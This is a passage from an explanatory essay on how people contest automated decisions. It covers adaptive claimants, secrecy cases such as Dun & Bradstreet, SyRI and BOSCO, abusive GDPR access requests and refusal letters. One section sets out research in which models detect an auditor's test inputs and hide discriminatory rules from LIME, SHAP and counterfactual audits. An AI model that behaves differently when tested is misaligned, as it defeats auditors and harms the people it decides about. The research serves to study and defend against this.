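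Learning works in the other direction, because a claimant may find out from each refusal what was missing and improve the next attempt. If the chance of success starts at 5 percent and rises by one point per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 63 percent. *SPINE* (2026) was designed to study such adaptation, with conversations of up to 25 turns in which each challenge responds to the model's last answer. Someone who fabricates evidence can learn from refusals, but so can an honest claimant who didn't know that the bank needed a second payslip.

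A limit on attempts also affects honest claimants. Suppose a reviewer approves a justified claim 60 percent of the time and a weak one 5 percent of the time, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt, 40 percent of justified claims fail. With three, only 6 percent fail, but the share of weak claims that succeed rises from 5 to 14 percent.

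## How decision-makers shape explanations and withhold rules

If Marta appeals, she will probably rely on the explanation the bank gave her. The bank would rather not lose the appeal, and it can choose an explanation that is of little use to her or refuse to reveal its rule. Researchers have studied the first tactic mostly in the laboratory, while the second has led to a series of court cases.

### Models that recognise a test

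LIME and SHAP are popular tools for finding out which inputs drove a decision. LIME explains the decision with a simple weighted sum of the inputs, while SHAP divides the score among the inputs as points. Both make many altered copies of the person's record and track how the model's output changes, so a regulator can run them without seeing inside the model.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest lender could exploit the randomly altered records these tools use to explain a decision. Random changes can produce unrealistic applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of tenure, and a second model can learn to tell them from real ones. The lender then applies a discriminatory rule to records that look real and a harmless rule to records that look altered. Because the tool tests mostly altered records, its explanation describes the harmless rule.

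Slack and colleagues used a discriminatory rule based only on race or, for the German loan data, only on gender. Their harmless rule used a single irrelevant input. The two middle columns of the table give the share of test cases in which that input replaced race or gender as the most important input. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the discriminatory rule.

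| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decision as the discriminatory rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (violent crime by area) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME hid the discrimination while making the same decisions as the discriminatory rule every time. Those built to fool SHAP on the crime data departed from the rule in a quarter of decisions. The lender also has to know which tool the regulator will use, because a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

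Counterfactual explanations tell refused applicants what changes would get them accepted, so an auditor might check whether refused women have to change as much as refused men to get a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that pass this check but treat the groups differently in use. Common methods find a counterfactual by starting at the person's record and moving step by step towards acceptance. The networks were trained so that a search from the true record finds similar changes for both groups, while a search from a slightly shifted record finds a much smaller change. In one illustration, the lender passes the audit, then secretly adds half a year to men's ages before generating their explanations, so men are told to make smaller changes.

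The effect was largest in the crime data. The average distance to a better prediction was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for other communities, which looks fair. After the shift, it fell to 1.8 for the other communities, a twentieth of what it had been. Across the other seven combinations of method and dataset, the distance shrank by a factor of 1.8 to 4.5. The networks were at most about three percentage points less accurate than an unmanipulated one. Starting the search at a randomly disturbed record nearly removed the twentyfold advantage, but that network was only 75 percent accurate, compared with 81 percent for the unmanipulated one. Smaller models and searches over fewer features were also harder to manipulate.

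These results are old, and work on both attack and defence has continued. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the first attack. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a later attack that uses different comparison cases for the auditor and for the people affected. It also reports a proof that a company can pass off an unfair model as fair, even when the model's decisions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations produced after the fact.

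A company that supplies the files for its own audit may not need a false explanation to look fair. Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. It sends the auditor 100 files of each sex, with 50 approvals in each group. Every file is genuine, yet the sample shows equal approval rates. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes research on such curated samples and calls the contest between companies and auditors an arms race. An auditor who draws the files at random from the full records avoids this problem.

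### Choosing among true explanations

A bank can mislead Marta without building a special model, because a complicated model has many true explanations for each decision. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German loan data. The choice of model also affects which explanations are available. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one type of model also worked for another, even though both had made the same decision about the person.

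Some true explanations cost the applicant more than others. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that a lender's counterfactual has to lead to a loan at a particular interest rate, which the lender chooses. Marta might get a loan at 9 percent by paying off 4,000 euros of debt, or at 6 percent by paying off 7,000. If the bank mentions only the first option, she may end up with the more expensive loan without knowing about the other.

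Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, define the practice precisely. The lender states how it ranks possible explanations, for example by how few changes they require. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't the top-ranked one. In their example, a 30-year-old woman earns 25,000 euros in a temporary job. The lender could tell her that it would have accepted her in either of these cases:

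- She earned 28,000 euros and were a man.
- She earned 26,000 euros, had a permanent job and were 31.

The first explanation requires two changes and the second three, so a lender that prefers the fewest changes should give her the first, which would expose its use of gender. But the lender can look at the list and then announce a different ranking. If it puts all features on a common scale and measures the distance between the two records, the second explanation ranks slightly ahead, with a distance of 1.025 compared with 1.044. Distance is a respectable measure, and nobody outside the lender can see that it chose the measure after looking at the explanations.

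Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could catch a lender that secretly avoids explanations mentioning sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the lender's code, model and stated ranking, which is more than any applicant gets. When the lender claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor could show that some were not the best available. When it claimed to rank them by the number of changes, many tied for first place, so the lender could usually choose one that didn't mention those attributes. Under that ranking, none of the first ten cases exposed the lender, and only eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checks ten randomly chosen cases has a 43 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and would have to check about 36 for a 95 percent chance of exposing the lender.

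Pooling explanations, as the OpenSCHUFA donors pooled their reports, would help even less. Hinns and colleagues consider detection without information about the model or the method infeasible under almost all realistic conditions. They recommend setting the procedure in advance so that others can reproduce it. An auditor would still have to check that the lender didn't try several procedures before choosing one.

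Under US law, a lender that uses a scoring system may give only reasons that it actually scored and may not leave out a principal one, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Congress wanted lenders to explain their decisions partly to discourage discrimination. Explanations can do that only if the stated reasons are the real ones. A lender that gave an innocuous reason for a refusal based on sex would break the rule, but the applicant could not tell from the letter.

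A letter can mislead without anyone intending it to. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studies explanations that language models write for refused requests, under rules that anyone can read in full. The explanations fail when they give only one of several reasons for a refusal. Suppose a benefit office refuses a claim because the form was late and the claimant's income was too high, but the letter mentions only the form. The claimant files on time and is refused again, even though everything in the first letter was true.

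### Whether explanations are still worth having

Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations of complex models are unsuitable when the two sides have opposing interests. They contrast this with cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation.

They argue that people can use an explanation to contest a decision only if it reveals the true reason, but that a complex model has no single true reason. Someone therefore has to choose among many accurate descriptions, and a bank will choose one that is hard to contest. They also argue that an examiner could check whether the explanation fits the model only by running test cases through the model, and that an examiner who can do that might as well ignore the explanation and test the model for discrimination directly.

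This argument is convincing for examiners. But Marta can't run test cases on the model, so her alternative to a selective explanation may be no explanation. A selective explanation can still be useful. If the bank truthfully tells her that it would have accepted her with 4,000 euros less debt, that is true even if the bank left out other changes that would also have got her accepted, and she can check whether she really owes the debt on her file. She is much less likely to learn that the model counts something it shouldn't.

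The argument is also weaker for simple models. With a rule such as 4 × income + 3 × tenure, the bank can disclose the weights and the cut-off, which leaves it no choice over how to explain a decision. Bordt and colleagues expect most of their criticism not to apply to such models, but they knew of no research that had tested these models between opposing parties.

Applicants could also choose the counterfactuals themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) discusses letting people query the model several times and decide what to vary. Marta could then ask what would have happened if she were a man. This limits the lender's power to select explanations, but she has to know which question to ask, and the evidence she needs may not exist. Each extra answer would also help anyone who wanted to copy the model.

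### How institutions respond to challengers

Outside the laboratory, institutions seem to rely less on clever explanations than on secrecy and delay. Pi and colleagues found that the companies and authorities in the 43 disputes they studied tended to push back, and sorted their responses into six groups. Some institutions denied responsibility or harm. Others defended the system as the best choice, tried to limit who could challenge it, kept the evidence secret, or made small concessions and delayed the rest.

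Keeping a system's rules secret limits what challengers can argue. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for people on Medicaid and claimed it was a trade secret. Because the plaintiffs could not examine the formula, they argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a commitment to replace the system. Idaho had not finished replacing it by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began. Houston teachers also had trouble examining the proprietary model that rated them, and they too won a favourable settlement by arguing about fair procedure.

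Decision-makers can also protect a system by making concessions. In Arkansas, where an algorithm cut many people's hours of home care, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit. A plaintiff has good reason to accept an exception, but accepting it ends a case that might have exposed the fault and helped others.

Delay can be worth money to an institution, just as it can to a person who objects. If a faulty formula underpays 2,000 people by 50 euros a month, the institution keeps 1.2 million euros for every year of litigation. Defending even a hopeless case can therefore save it money, unless the court is likely to order back payments.

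Pi and colleagues worked from public sources and chose cases that had attracted attention, so their study doesn't show how common these tactics are. Not every refusal or denial is in bad faith, and Pi and colleagues accept that an institution may sometimes be right to blame a human operator for an error.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case on secrecy, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began with the ten-euro phone contract. The judgment describes how little the customer, known as CK, gained by winning. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency to explain its assessment of her. The agency had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more.

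That statement may be true, but it is useless as an explanation. Even if age, address and sex count equally, CK still doesn't know which of them lowered her score, or by how much. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, and the decision became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused on the ground that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing new since the judgment.

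She sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the value assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer. The referring Austrian court agreed that only this information would let anyone verify what the agency had said. But disclosing it would also have given CK the agency's complete model and data about other people. The court asked the Court of Justice whether the law required that much disclosure.

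The Court of Justice examined the wording, context and purpose of the right in February 2025. It held that the agency must explain its procedure in a way CK can understand, because the right is meant to let her give her view and contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible, so she has no general right to receive the algorithm.

This leaves open how she would know that an intelligible explanation is also honest, which was the point of the expert's list. The court addresses this in the part of its ruling on secrecy. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the GDPR rules out national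 laws, such as Austria's, that generally deny access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

A claim of secrecy now leads to an inspection instead of ending the matter. In this inspection, called in camera review, an official sees the material but the other side doesn't. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary, welcomes this as a first step but notes that consumers still can't demand the information directly. CK depends on an official having the time and skill to compare the explanation with the model.

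The agency based its argument on commercial value, not on the risk of gaming. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A rule can meet that definition even if nobody could game it, so the agency didn't have to show that customers would manipulate their data. The reasons it gave for withholding the formula don't suggest that they would.

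### The gaming argument in court

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) linked records from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups sued. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that citizens could otherwise adjust their behaviour to game the system.

On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but the state had not given it verifiable information about the model, so the judges couldn't check how the state said SyRI worked. In 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court had taken a similar view of automated property valuations.

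The state's argument was plausible. If a fraud model flags homes that use too little water for the number of people registered there, a claimant who knows this can leave a tap running. But the argument was only a prediction, and there could hardly have been evidence of anyone doing this while the indicators were secret. It also doesn't explain why the judges couldn't see the model, since showing it to them in confidence would not have warned fraudsters.

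Spain's government kept the source code of a program called BOSCO secret, although the rules it applied were public. BOSCO checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE, 2026) describes an application for the discount that BOSCO rejected automatically. This testimony and others led the transparency group Civio to request the source code in 2018. In 2019, Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts agreed with the council.

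The reasons appear in the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court ruling that ended the case. The lower court had relied on intellectual property and on a report by the head of IT at the ministry that runs the system. The official warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses, then read or change data on people's incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence. They might also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

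None of those serious risks involves an applicant who changes her data to qualify. The lower court mentioned a legal exception for the state's inspection and control work, under which a gaming argument would fit, but the report it relied on was about hacking. Gaming was also unlikely, because a published decree already sets out who is entitled to the discount. The code could only show whether the program follows the decree. As a fallback, Civio asked for just the part of the code that makes the decision, to compare with the decree.

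In September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code. Civio (2025) reports that the ruling rules out total secrecy on grounds of national security or intellectual property. Civio won the case and has an interest in reading the ruling broadly, but the order to hand over the code is clear. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, writes that Civio is preparing new requests based on the ruling, including for algorithms used in social security and public employment services.

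BOSCO applies entitlement rules, which people need to know in order to claim. SyRI looked for signs of fraud, which become less useful once people know them. The gaming argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for rules like SyRI's, although it doesn't justify withholding them from courts.

### Exceptions written into law

From 1 January 2027, California's rules on automated decisions, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, will require businesses to explain significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing and jobs. The rules let businesses leave out trade secrets and any information that would compromise their ability to resist fraud, prevent security incidents or keep people physically safe.

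The exception is sensible for a bank that checks whether applicants have invented their employers. But the business first decides what would compromise its defences, and a person who receives little explanation knows too little to dispute that decision. Lenders also have some reason to treat an ordinary credit model as part of their fraud controls, since borrowers who lie and borrowers who can't repay cause similar losses.

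The GDPR leaves such exceptions to legislation. Under Article 23, a country can restrict the right of access to protect other people's rights and certain public interests, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Where relevant, the law has to define the scope of the restriction and include safeguards against abuse. It also has to let people know about the restriction, unless that would defeat its purpose.

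To test a claim that disclosure invites gaming, a regulator could examine each input separately. An agency whose fraud model uses registered income and water consumption could disclose its use of income, which the tax office already verifies, and keep its use of water consumption secret. If a rule has already leaked, the regulator can look for signs of gaming in the data, such as the jump at the eligibility threshold in Colombia. A decision-maker that found a similar jump in its own records would have much stronger grounds for secrecy than one that only predicted gaming.

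## When the law lets a request be refused as abusive

A company with no secret to protect can still argue that a request is abusive. Lawyers call it an abuse of rights when someone meets the formal conditions of a right but defeats its purpose. Under Article 12(5) of the GDPR, if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for example because the person keeps repeating it, the company may charge a reasonable fee for the administrative cost or refuse to act. The company has to prove that the request meets this standard, whereas a US credit bureau may drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous.

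Article 12(5) applies to every request under Articles 15 to 22, including corrections, objections and requests for human review. Article 15 gives Marta a right to a copy of her data and a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", so the bank could refuse either request on the same grounds. A judgment about an optician's newsletter is therefore relevant to people who want a bank to explain its model.

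### A newsletter and a claim for 1,000 euros

The leading judgment, *Brillen Rottler*, concerned a request for access to personal data and involved no AI system or automated decision. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany. Thirteen days later he asked the company for access to his data. It refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters that said he systematically subscribed to newsletters, requested access and then claimed compensation. He insisted that his request was legitimate and demanded at least 1,000 euros for non-material damage he said the refusal had caused.

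The local court in Arnsberg asked whether a person's first request to a company could already be "excessive", a word that suggests quantity. On 19 March 2026 the Court of Justice answered that it could. The company must prove that the request met the GDPR's formal conditions without serving the regulation's purpose, and that the person intended to gain an advantage, in this case compensation, by artificially creating the conditions for it.

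To judge the intention, courts must look at all the circumstances, including whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how much time passed before the request and how they behaved. *C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026), a commentary on a consumer law blog, adds that the company must prove the abuse unequivocally. Public information about a person's other requests and claims can count, but only if other evidence supports it. The optician could point out that nobody has to subscribe to its newsletter and that thirteen days is a short time. But a subscriber annoyed by the first advertisement might also have made a request that soon. The Arnsberg court has to decide which account is true.

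The Court had already held in January 2025 that the number of complaints alone does not prove abuse. A man had sent the Austrian data protection authority 77 complaints against various companies in about 20 months, and the authority had declined to deal with any more. The Court held that the authority had to show an abusive intention, because a person whose rights many companies have violated has a valid complaint against each of them.

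*Brillen Rottler* also settled that people can claim compensation when a company wrongly refuses access, even if it handled their data lawfully. According to the commentary, the reasoning is that companies typically violate rights such as access, correction and deletion by doing nothing, so these rights would lose much of their force if only unlawful processing led to compensation.

Claimants still have to show that they suffered actual damage and that the violation caused it. Losing control of one's data, or not knowing whether a company is using it, can count as damage. But a person receives no compensation if their own conduct was the determining cause of the damage, as when they hand over data only to create a claim.

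If the optician can't prove abuse, its refusal was unlawful and it must answer the request. It might still not have to pay compensation, because the man would have to prove that the refusal caused him damage, and a court might doubt that it did when the data were only a name and an email address.

### Using access to prepare a lawsuit

Under an earlier judgment, *FT v DW* (case C-307/22, October 2023), people can request their data for a purpose unrelated to data protection. A patient in Germany who suspected that a dentist had made mistakes asked for a copy of the treatment records to prepare a claim. The dentist wanted the patient to pay for the copies, as German law provided. The Court held that the first copy had to be free. The GDPR doesn't require people to give a reason for requesting access, so a company can't refuse because it dislikes the reason.

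The two rulings seem to conflict. In *Brillen Rottler*, the Court asked whether the man wanted to know how the company used his data and to check that this use was lawful. The patient in the earlier case wanted neither. The summary of the later ruling on the legal blog Inside Privacy makes the problem worse. Its example of an excessive request is one made for purposes other than learning about the processing and protecting GDPR rights, which on its own would cover the patient too.

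If the dentist had made a mistake, the patient's claim existed before the request for records and would have survived a prompt and complete answer. The newsletter subscriber's claim, however, depended on the optician's failure to answer. A complete reply would have told him that the optician held the data he had typed in two weeks earlier, and he would have had nothing to sue over.

A company can therefore ask whether a prompt and complete answer would give the person what they want. This is not the Court's test, and it doesn't resolve cases where someone wants the answer but will also claim compensation if they don't get it. In its press release, the Court refers to requests made for the sole purpose of claiming compensation, which suggests that a mixed motive is not enough for a refusal.

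### Applying the test to four requesters

Marta, a refused loan applicant who is preparing a lawsuit, is in a position close to the patient's. She gave the bank her data because she wanted a loan, and she made her request only after the bank refused her. The bank can't reject the request just because a lawyer wrote it or because the answer might help her win. It would have a better argument if she sent the same request every week although nothing had changed. It may be able to withhold trade secrets from its answer, but that doesn't make her request abusive.

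The people who donated their SCHUFA reports to OpenSCHUFA wanted to know how SCHUFA scored everyone. They would have gained nothing from a refusal, and they had not supplied their data to create a right, because SCHUFA had collected most of it from banks and other companies. Taking part required only one request, so the size of the campaign doesn't make any single request repetitive. If a campaign's organisers openly urged people to swamp a company, the company could more easily challenge the requests as abusive, because it could use the appeal as evidence of intention.

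In 2021, an Amsterdam court rejected Uber's argument that drivers working with a trade union had abused the right of access by requesting their data. The court saw no abuse in drivers wanting to clarify their employment position or gather evidence against the company.

The Court developed its test for serial compensation claimants, but refusing their requests is still risky for a company. Suppose a claimant subscribes to 100 newsletters and requests access from each company, at a cost of 5 euros a time. If ten companies fail to answer and four of them pay 500 euros to avoid a lawsuit, he collects 2,000 euros after spending 500. If all 100 companies answer, he loses the 500 euros. For a company that holds only his name and email address, answering is cheaper than proving that he is a fraud. An employer that would have to search ten years of emails has more reason to contest a request.

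Lawsuits alone would not distinguish him from a privacy activist, who might also write to 100 companies and sue the ten that don't reply. If she wants the replies, for example to publish a comparison, she is using the right to find out who obeys the law.

If the rival lender from the extraction attacks asks for explanations on behalf of invented applicants, a bank that notices can reject the requests without relying on Article 12(5), because the GDPR protects only real people. But a convincing forgery gives the bank no reason to check, and some lenders send reasons with every credit refusal without waiting for a request.

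The harder case is one where a rival recruits 21 real people to apply with their true data and pass on the explanations. They apply only to create a right to an explanation, which resembles signing up for a newsletter only to create a claim. The Court's general definition of abuse refers to any advantage from EU rules, so it might cover them. However, these applicants want a complete answer, and under *FT v DW* they need not give a reason. Courts have not decided between these arguments. A bank worried about copying would probably do better to claim a trade secret, because an authority or court could weigh that claim without establishing what the applicants intended.

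### The proposal to widen the exception

In November 2025, four months before *Brillen Rottler*, the European Commission proposed a wider exception for access requests as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Companies could refuse or charge for access if a person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", a phrase quoted in an article on Mondaq, a site for law firms' publications. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that the Commission expects the package to save up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029.

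The effect depends on what "abuses" means. If using the right for any other purpose is an abuse, the amendment overturns *FT v DW*, and companies could refuse requests from both Marta and the data donors. If the company must show an abuse as well as another purpose, little changes. The recital that explains the amendment doesn't settle this, because it defines abuse as abusing the right for other purposes. But its examples are narrow: provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation, using the right excessively only to cause harm, and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The Mondaq article calls the practical impact speculative.

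Two further changes are clearer. Companies would have to prove only to a "reasonable level" that a request is excessive, and "overly broad and undifferentiated" requests would count as excessive. The second change would be hard on people who don't know what data a company holds. Marta might ask for all her data because she doesn't know that the bank has a file of court records, and the bank could tell her to be more specific.

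The Commission wants to lower the standard of proof because a small business has little hope of proving what a stranger intended. That argument is reasonable, but the Court has since allowed companies to refuse the clearest kind of extortion under existing law. A lower standard would also help a bank that merely suspects Marta's motives. If 5 in 100 requests are abusive and a company wrongly suspects 10 percent of the honest ones, it will refuse 9 or 10 honest people and at most 5 abusers.

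Critics see the change as a threat to people who use access requests to gather evidence. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that it would weaken a central tool for uncovering unlawful processing, discrimination and profiling. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also objects to restricting the right of access.

The most detailed criticism comes from the European Trade Union Institute, whose researchers Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how four successful workplace cases might have gone under the proposed rules. According to Turki, one case involved six Uber drivers who wanted to know how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber, and the Indian company Ola in a similar case, to disclose specified data and meaningful information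 about certain automated decisions. The researchers conclude that under the proposal, companies could argue that such drivers only wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

This is a legal argument, not a forecast, and a trade union institute has an interest in it. Courts might read "abuses" narrowly and reach the same result. Even then, workers would first have to challenge the refusal, and many would presumably give up. The companies in these cases hold the records that would show whether the workers were right.

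The member states have moved away from the Commission's wording. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft, removes the phrase about other purposes from the recital, along with the lower standard of proof and the passage on broad requests. Under the draft, a request under any data protection right is excessive if the company can demonstrate an abusive intention, a test close to the one in *Brillen Rottler*, but repeated requests are not automatically excessive.

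But it adds a new example of abuse, a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". This presumably means requests meant to disrupt a trial. A bank might still claim that this covers Marta's request, since she hopes the answer will make the bank lose in court.

The governments did not adopt that draft in June. Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from the Czech trade association AAVIT. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October, and the wording on access may have changed by then. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreement.

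The European Parliament must agree on its position before negotiations can begin, and was due to do so in February 2027. In its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. Nordic business organisations have proposed seven amendments that would strengthen the simplification. For now, companies have to apply Article 12(5) as the Court interpreted it in March.

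### The British standard

British law kept the words "manifestly unfounded or excessive" after the UK left the EU, but Court of Justice rulings made since the end of 2020 don't bind British courts. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, considers a request manifestly unfounded if it is malicious and serves only to harass the organisation, or if the person clearly doesn't intend to exercise the right, for example because they offer to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. The lawyer Miriam Everett likewise identifies intent, and not just the number of requests, as the decisive factor in *Brillen Rottler*.

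The British courts have taken different views of people who request data for a lawsuit. In *Dawson-Damer v Taylor Wessing* (2017), the Court of Appeal held that beneficiaries in a trust dispute could demand their data from a law firm even if they wanted to use it in litigation. Three years later, in *Lees v Lloyds Bank*, a High Court judge was less sympathetic to a borrower who had sent the bank numerous repetitive requests while trying to keep his properties. The judge thought the repetition and his purpose would have been good reasons to refuse him, but didn't need to rely on them because the bank had already answered adequately.

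The previous Conservative government wanted to let organisations refuse "vexatious" requests, a term that would have made it easier to consider a person's motives. Its bill lapsed when the 2024 election was called. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the old standard and instead made broad requests less work to answer by confirming that organisations need only make a reasonable and proportionate search. If Marta asks a British bank for everything, the bank can leave out a backup tape that would take weeks to restore, but it can't use her plans for the data as a reason to refuse the request.

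### Unfounded complaints to online platforms

Under the EU's rule for complaints to online platforms, the first question is whether the complaints have merit. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to provide a free internal complaint system, though small companies are exempt. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain and lets them challenge a decision to leave up content they reported. Qualified staff must supervise the answers, and a platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

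Under Article 21, users can next take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, for free or for a nominal fee. If they win, the platform pays the body's fees and reimburses their reasonable expenses. If they lose, they don't have to reimburse the platform unless the body finds that they manifestly acted in bad faith. The body's fees may not exceed its costs.

Platforms therefore have to pay even for hopeless cases. If a dispute body charged 100 euros a case, a group that filed 1,000 weak disputes would cost a platform 100,000 euros, at little expense to itself. The Act has two safeguards apart from the bad-faith rule. A platform may refuse to take part if a dispute over the same content and the same grounds has already been resolved, which stops people from trying one body after another. The decisions also don't bind the platform, so people have less to gain from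 filing.

Few people use these bodies. In the second half of 2025, they decided one dispute for roughly every 3,500 complaints that platforms had rejected in full. Free access has not led to mass filing, unlike in the Netherlands, where the fixed awards gave firms a reason to file. Users may also not know about the bodies, or may see little point in a decision that the platform can ignore.

If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded complaints to a platform's internal system, Article 23 requires the platform to warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. The platform must consider each case individually, including the number of unfounded complaints, their share of all the person's complaints, the seriousness of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention. Suppose two users each file 20 unfounded complaints in a month. One files nothing else,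 so the unfounded share is 100 percent. The other is a photographers' association that also files 380 justified complaints, which brings its unfounded share down to 5 percent.

Platforms appear to apply this rule very differently. YouTube, which issued most of the suspensions in the second half of 2025, imposed one for every four or five complaints it handled, compared with one for about every 290 on the other platforms. Unless many of YouTube's complaints are missing from the count, it can't have waited for more than four or five complaints, on average, before suspending someone, which is a low threshold for "frequently".

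A platform that suspends a complainant has fewer complaints to answer, which makes its own decisions look better. Under the GDPR, a company likewise decides first whether a request is abusive, but it carries the burden of proof if the person goes to court. A person whose complaints a platform has stopped processing can still take the original decision to an independent body. The platform may then have to pay for the dispute, which gives it some reason not to suspend people too readily.

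## Explanations that support a challenge and reveal less of the model

A bank has less reason to refuse requests or claim secrecy if it can explain a decision without giving its model away. To challenge a decision, Marta needs to know which data the bank used, whether they are correct, whether a forbidden or irrelevant factor counted against her, and which rule the bank applied. She can learn most of this without being told the cut-off or the nearest case that the bank would have accepted, which are the details most useful to someone trying to copy the model.

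### A refusal letter without a counterfactual

Suppose the bank refuses Marta's loan and sends her the following:

- the data it used and where each entry came from, including 7,000 euros of card debt and a court judgment for unpaid rent
- the main reasons for the refusal in order of weight, which are the judgment and then the debt
- the result of a test in which the bank changed her sex and nationality, separately and together, and the model refused her every time
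- the version of the model and the date from which the bank has used it

Marta sees that the judgment belongs to a woman with the same name. She sends proof, the bank corrects the entry and runs the model again, and her score rises from 0.87 to 0.93, above the cut-off of 0.90. She didn't need to know either score, the cut-off, or how much less debt would have got her the loan.

A copier who received the same letter would learn the names of the inputs, the two that mattered most and a few yes-or-no answers. The halving method would take about 200 such answers to reveal a linear model with 20 inputs, ten for each of 20 points on the boundary. A single exact counterfactual can reveal the same model.

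The letter has a good chance of satisfying the Court of Justice, whose Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggested counterfactuals but did not require them. However, it would serve an applicant poorly if her data are all correct. She would know that her debt counted against her, but not how much of it to pay off.

### Grounds for a review and grounds for a reversal

A counterfactual can seem to prove that a refusal was wrong when it doesn't. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German loan data and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more would help, but the tree's mistake may be approving the larger loan rather than refusing the smaller one. The tree was also deliberately poor. It was correct in 68 percent of test cases, and approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate because 70 percent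 of borrowers in the dataset were good.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote separate evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. They adopt the first, lower standard, which requires a serious possibility of error. By that standard, the applicant refused over 38 could reasonably ask for a review, but not yet for the loan. A bank that demanded proof of an error before reviewing a decision would be asking for evidence that often only a review can produce.

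Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is wrong. She would notice the error if the counterfactual happened to mention that ratio, but it might mention her savings instead. If the bank showed her the record, she could check every entry.

Counterfactuals that help show discrimination concern things people can't easily change, such as race or sex. Advice on how to get a loan concerns things they can change, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. The bank also has to test combinations, because a model might favour white men without favouring white women or men of other races. Three attributes with one alternative each give seven changes to test, counting single changes and combinations, and five give 31. The bank can run all these tests itself and report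 the result in one sentence.

Such a test can't settle every case. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after personality tests. Even if better results would have got him an interview, he still had to show that his illness had lowered his results and that it didn't affect his work.

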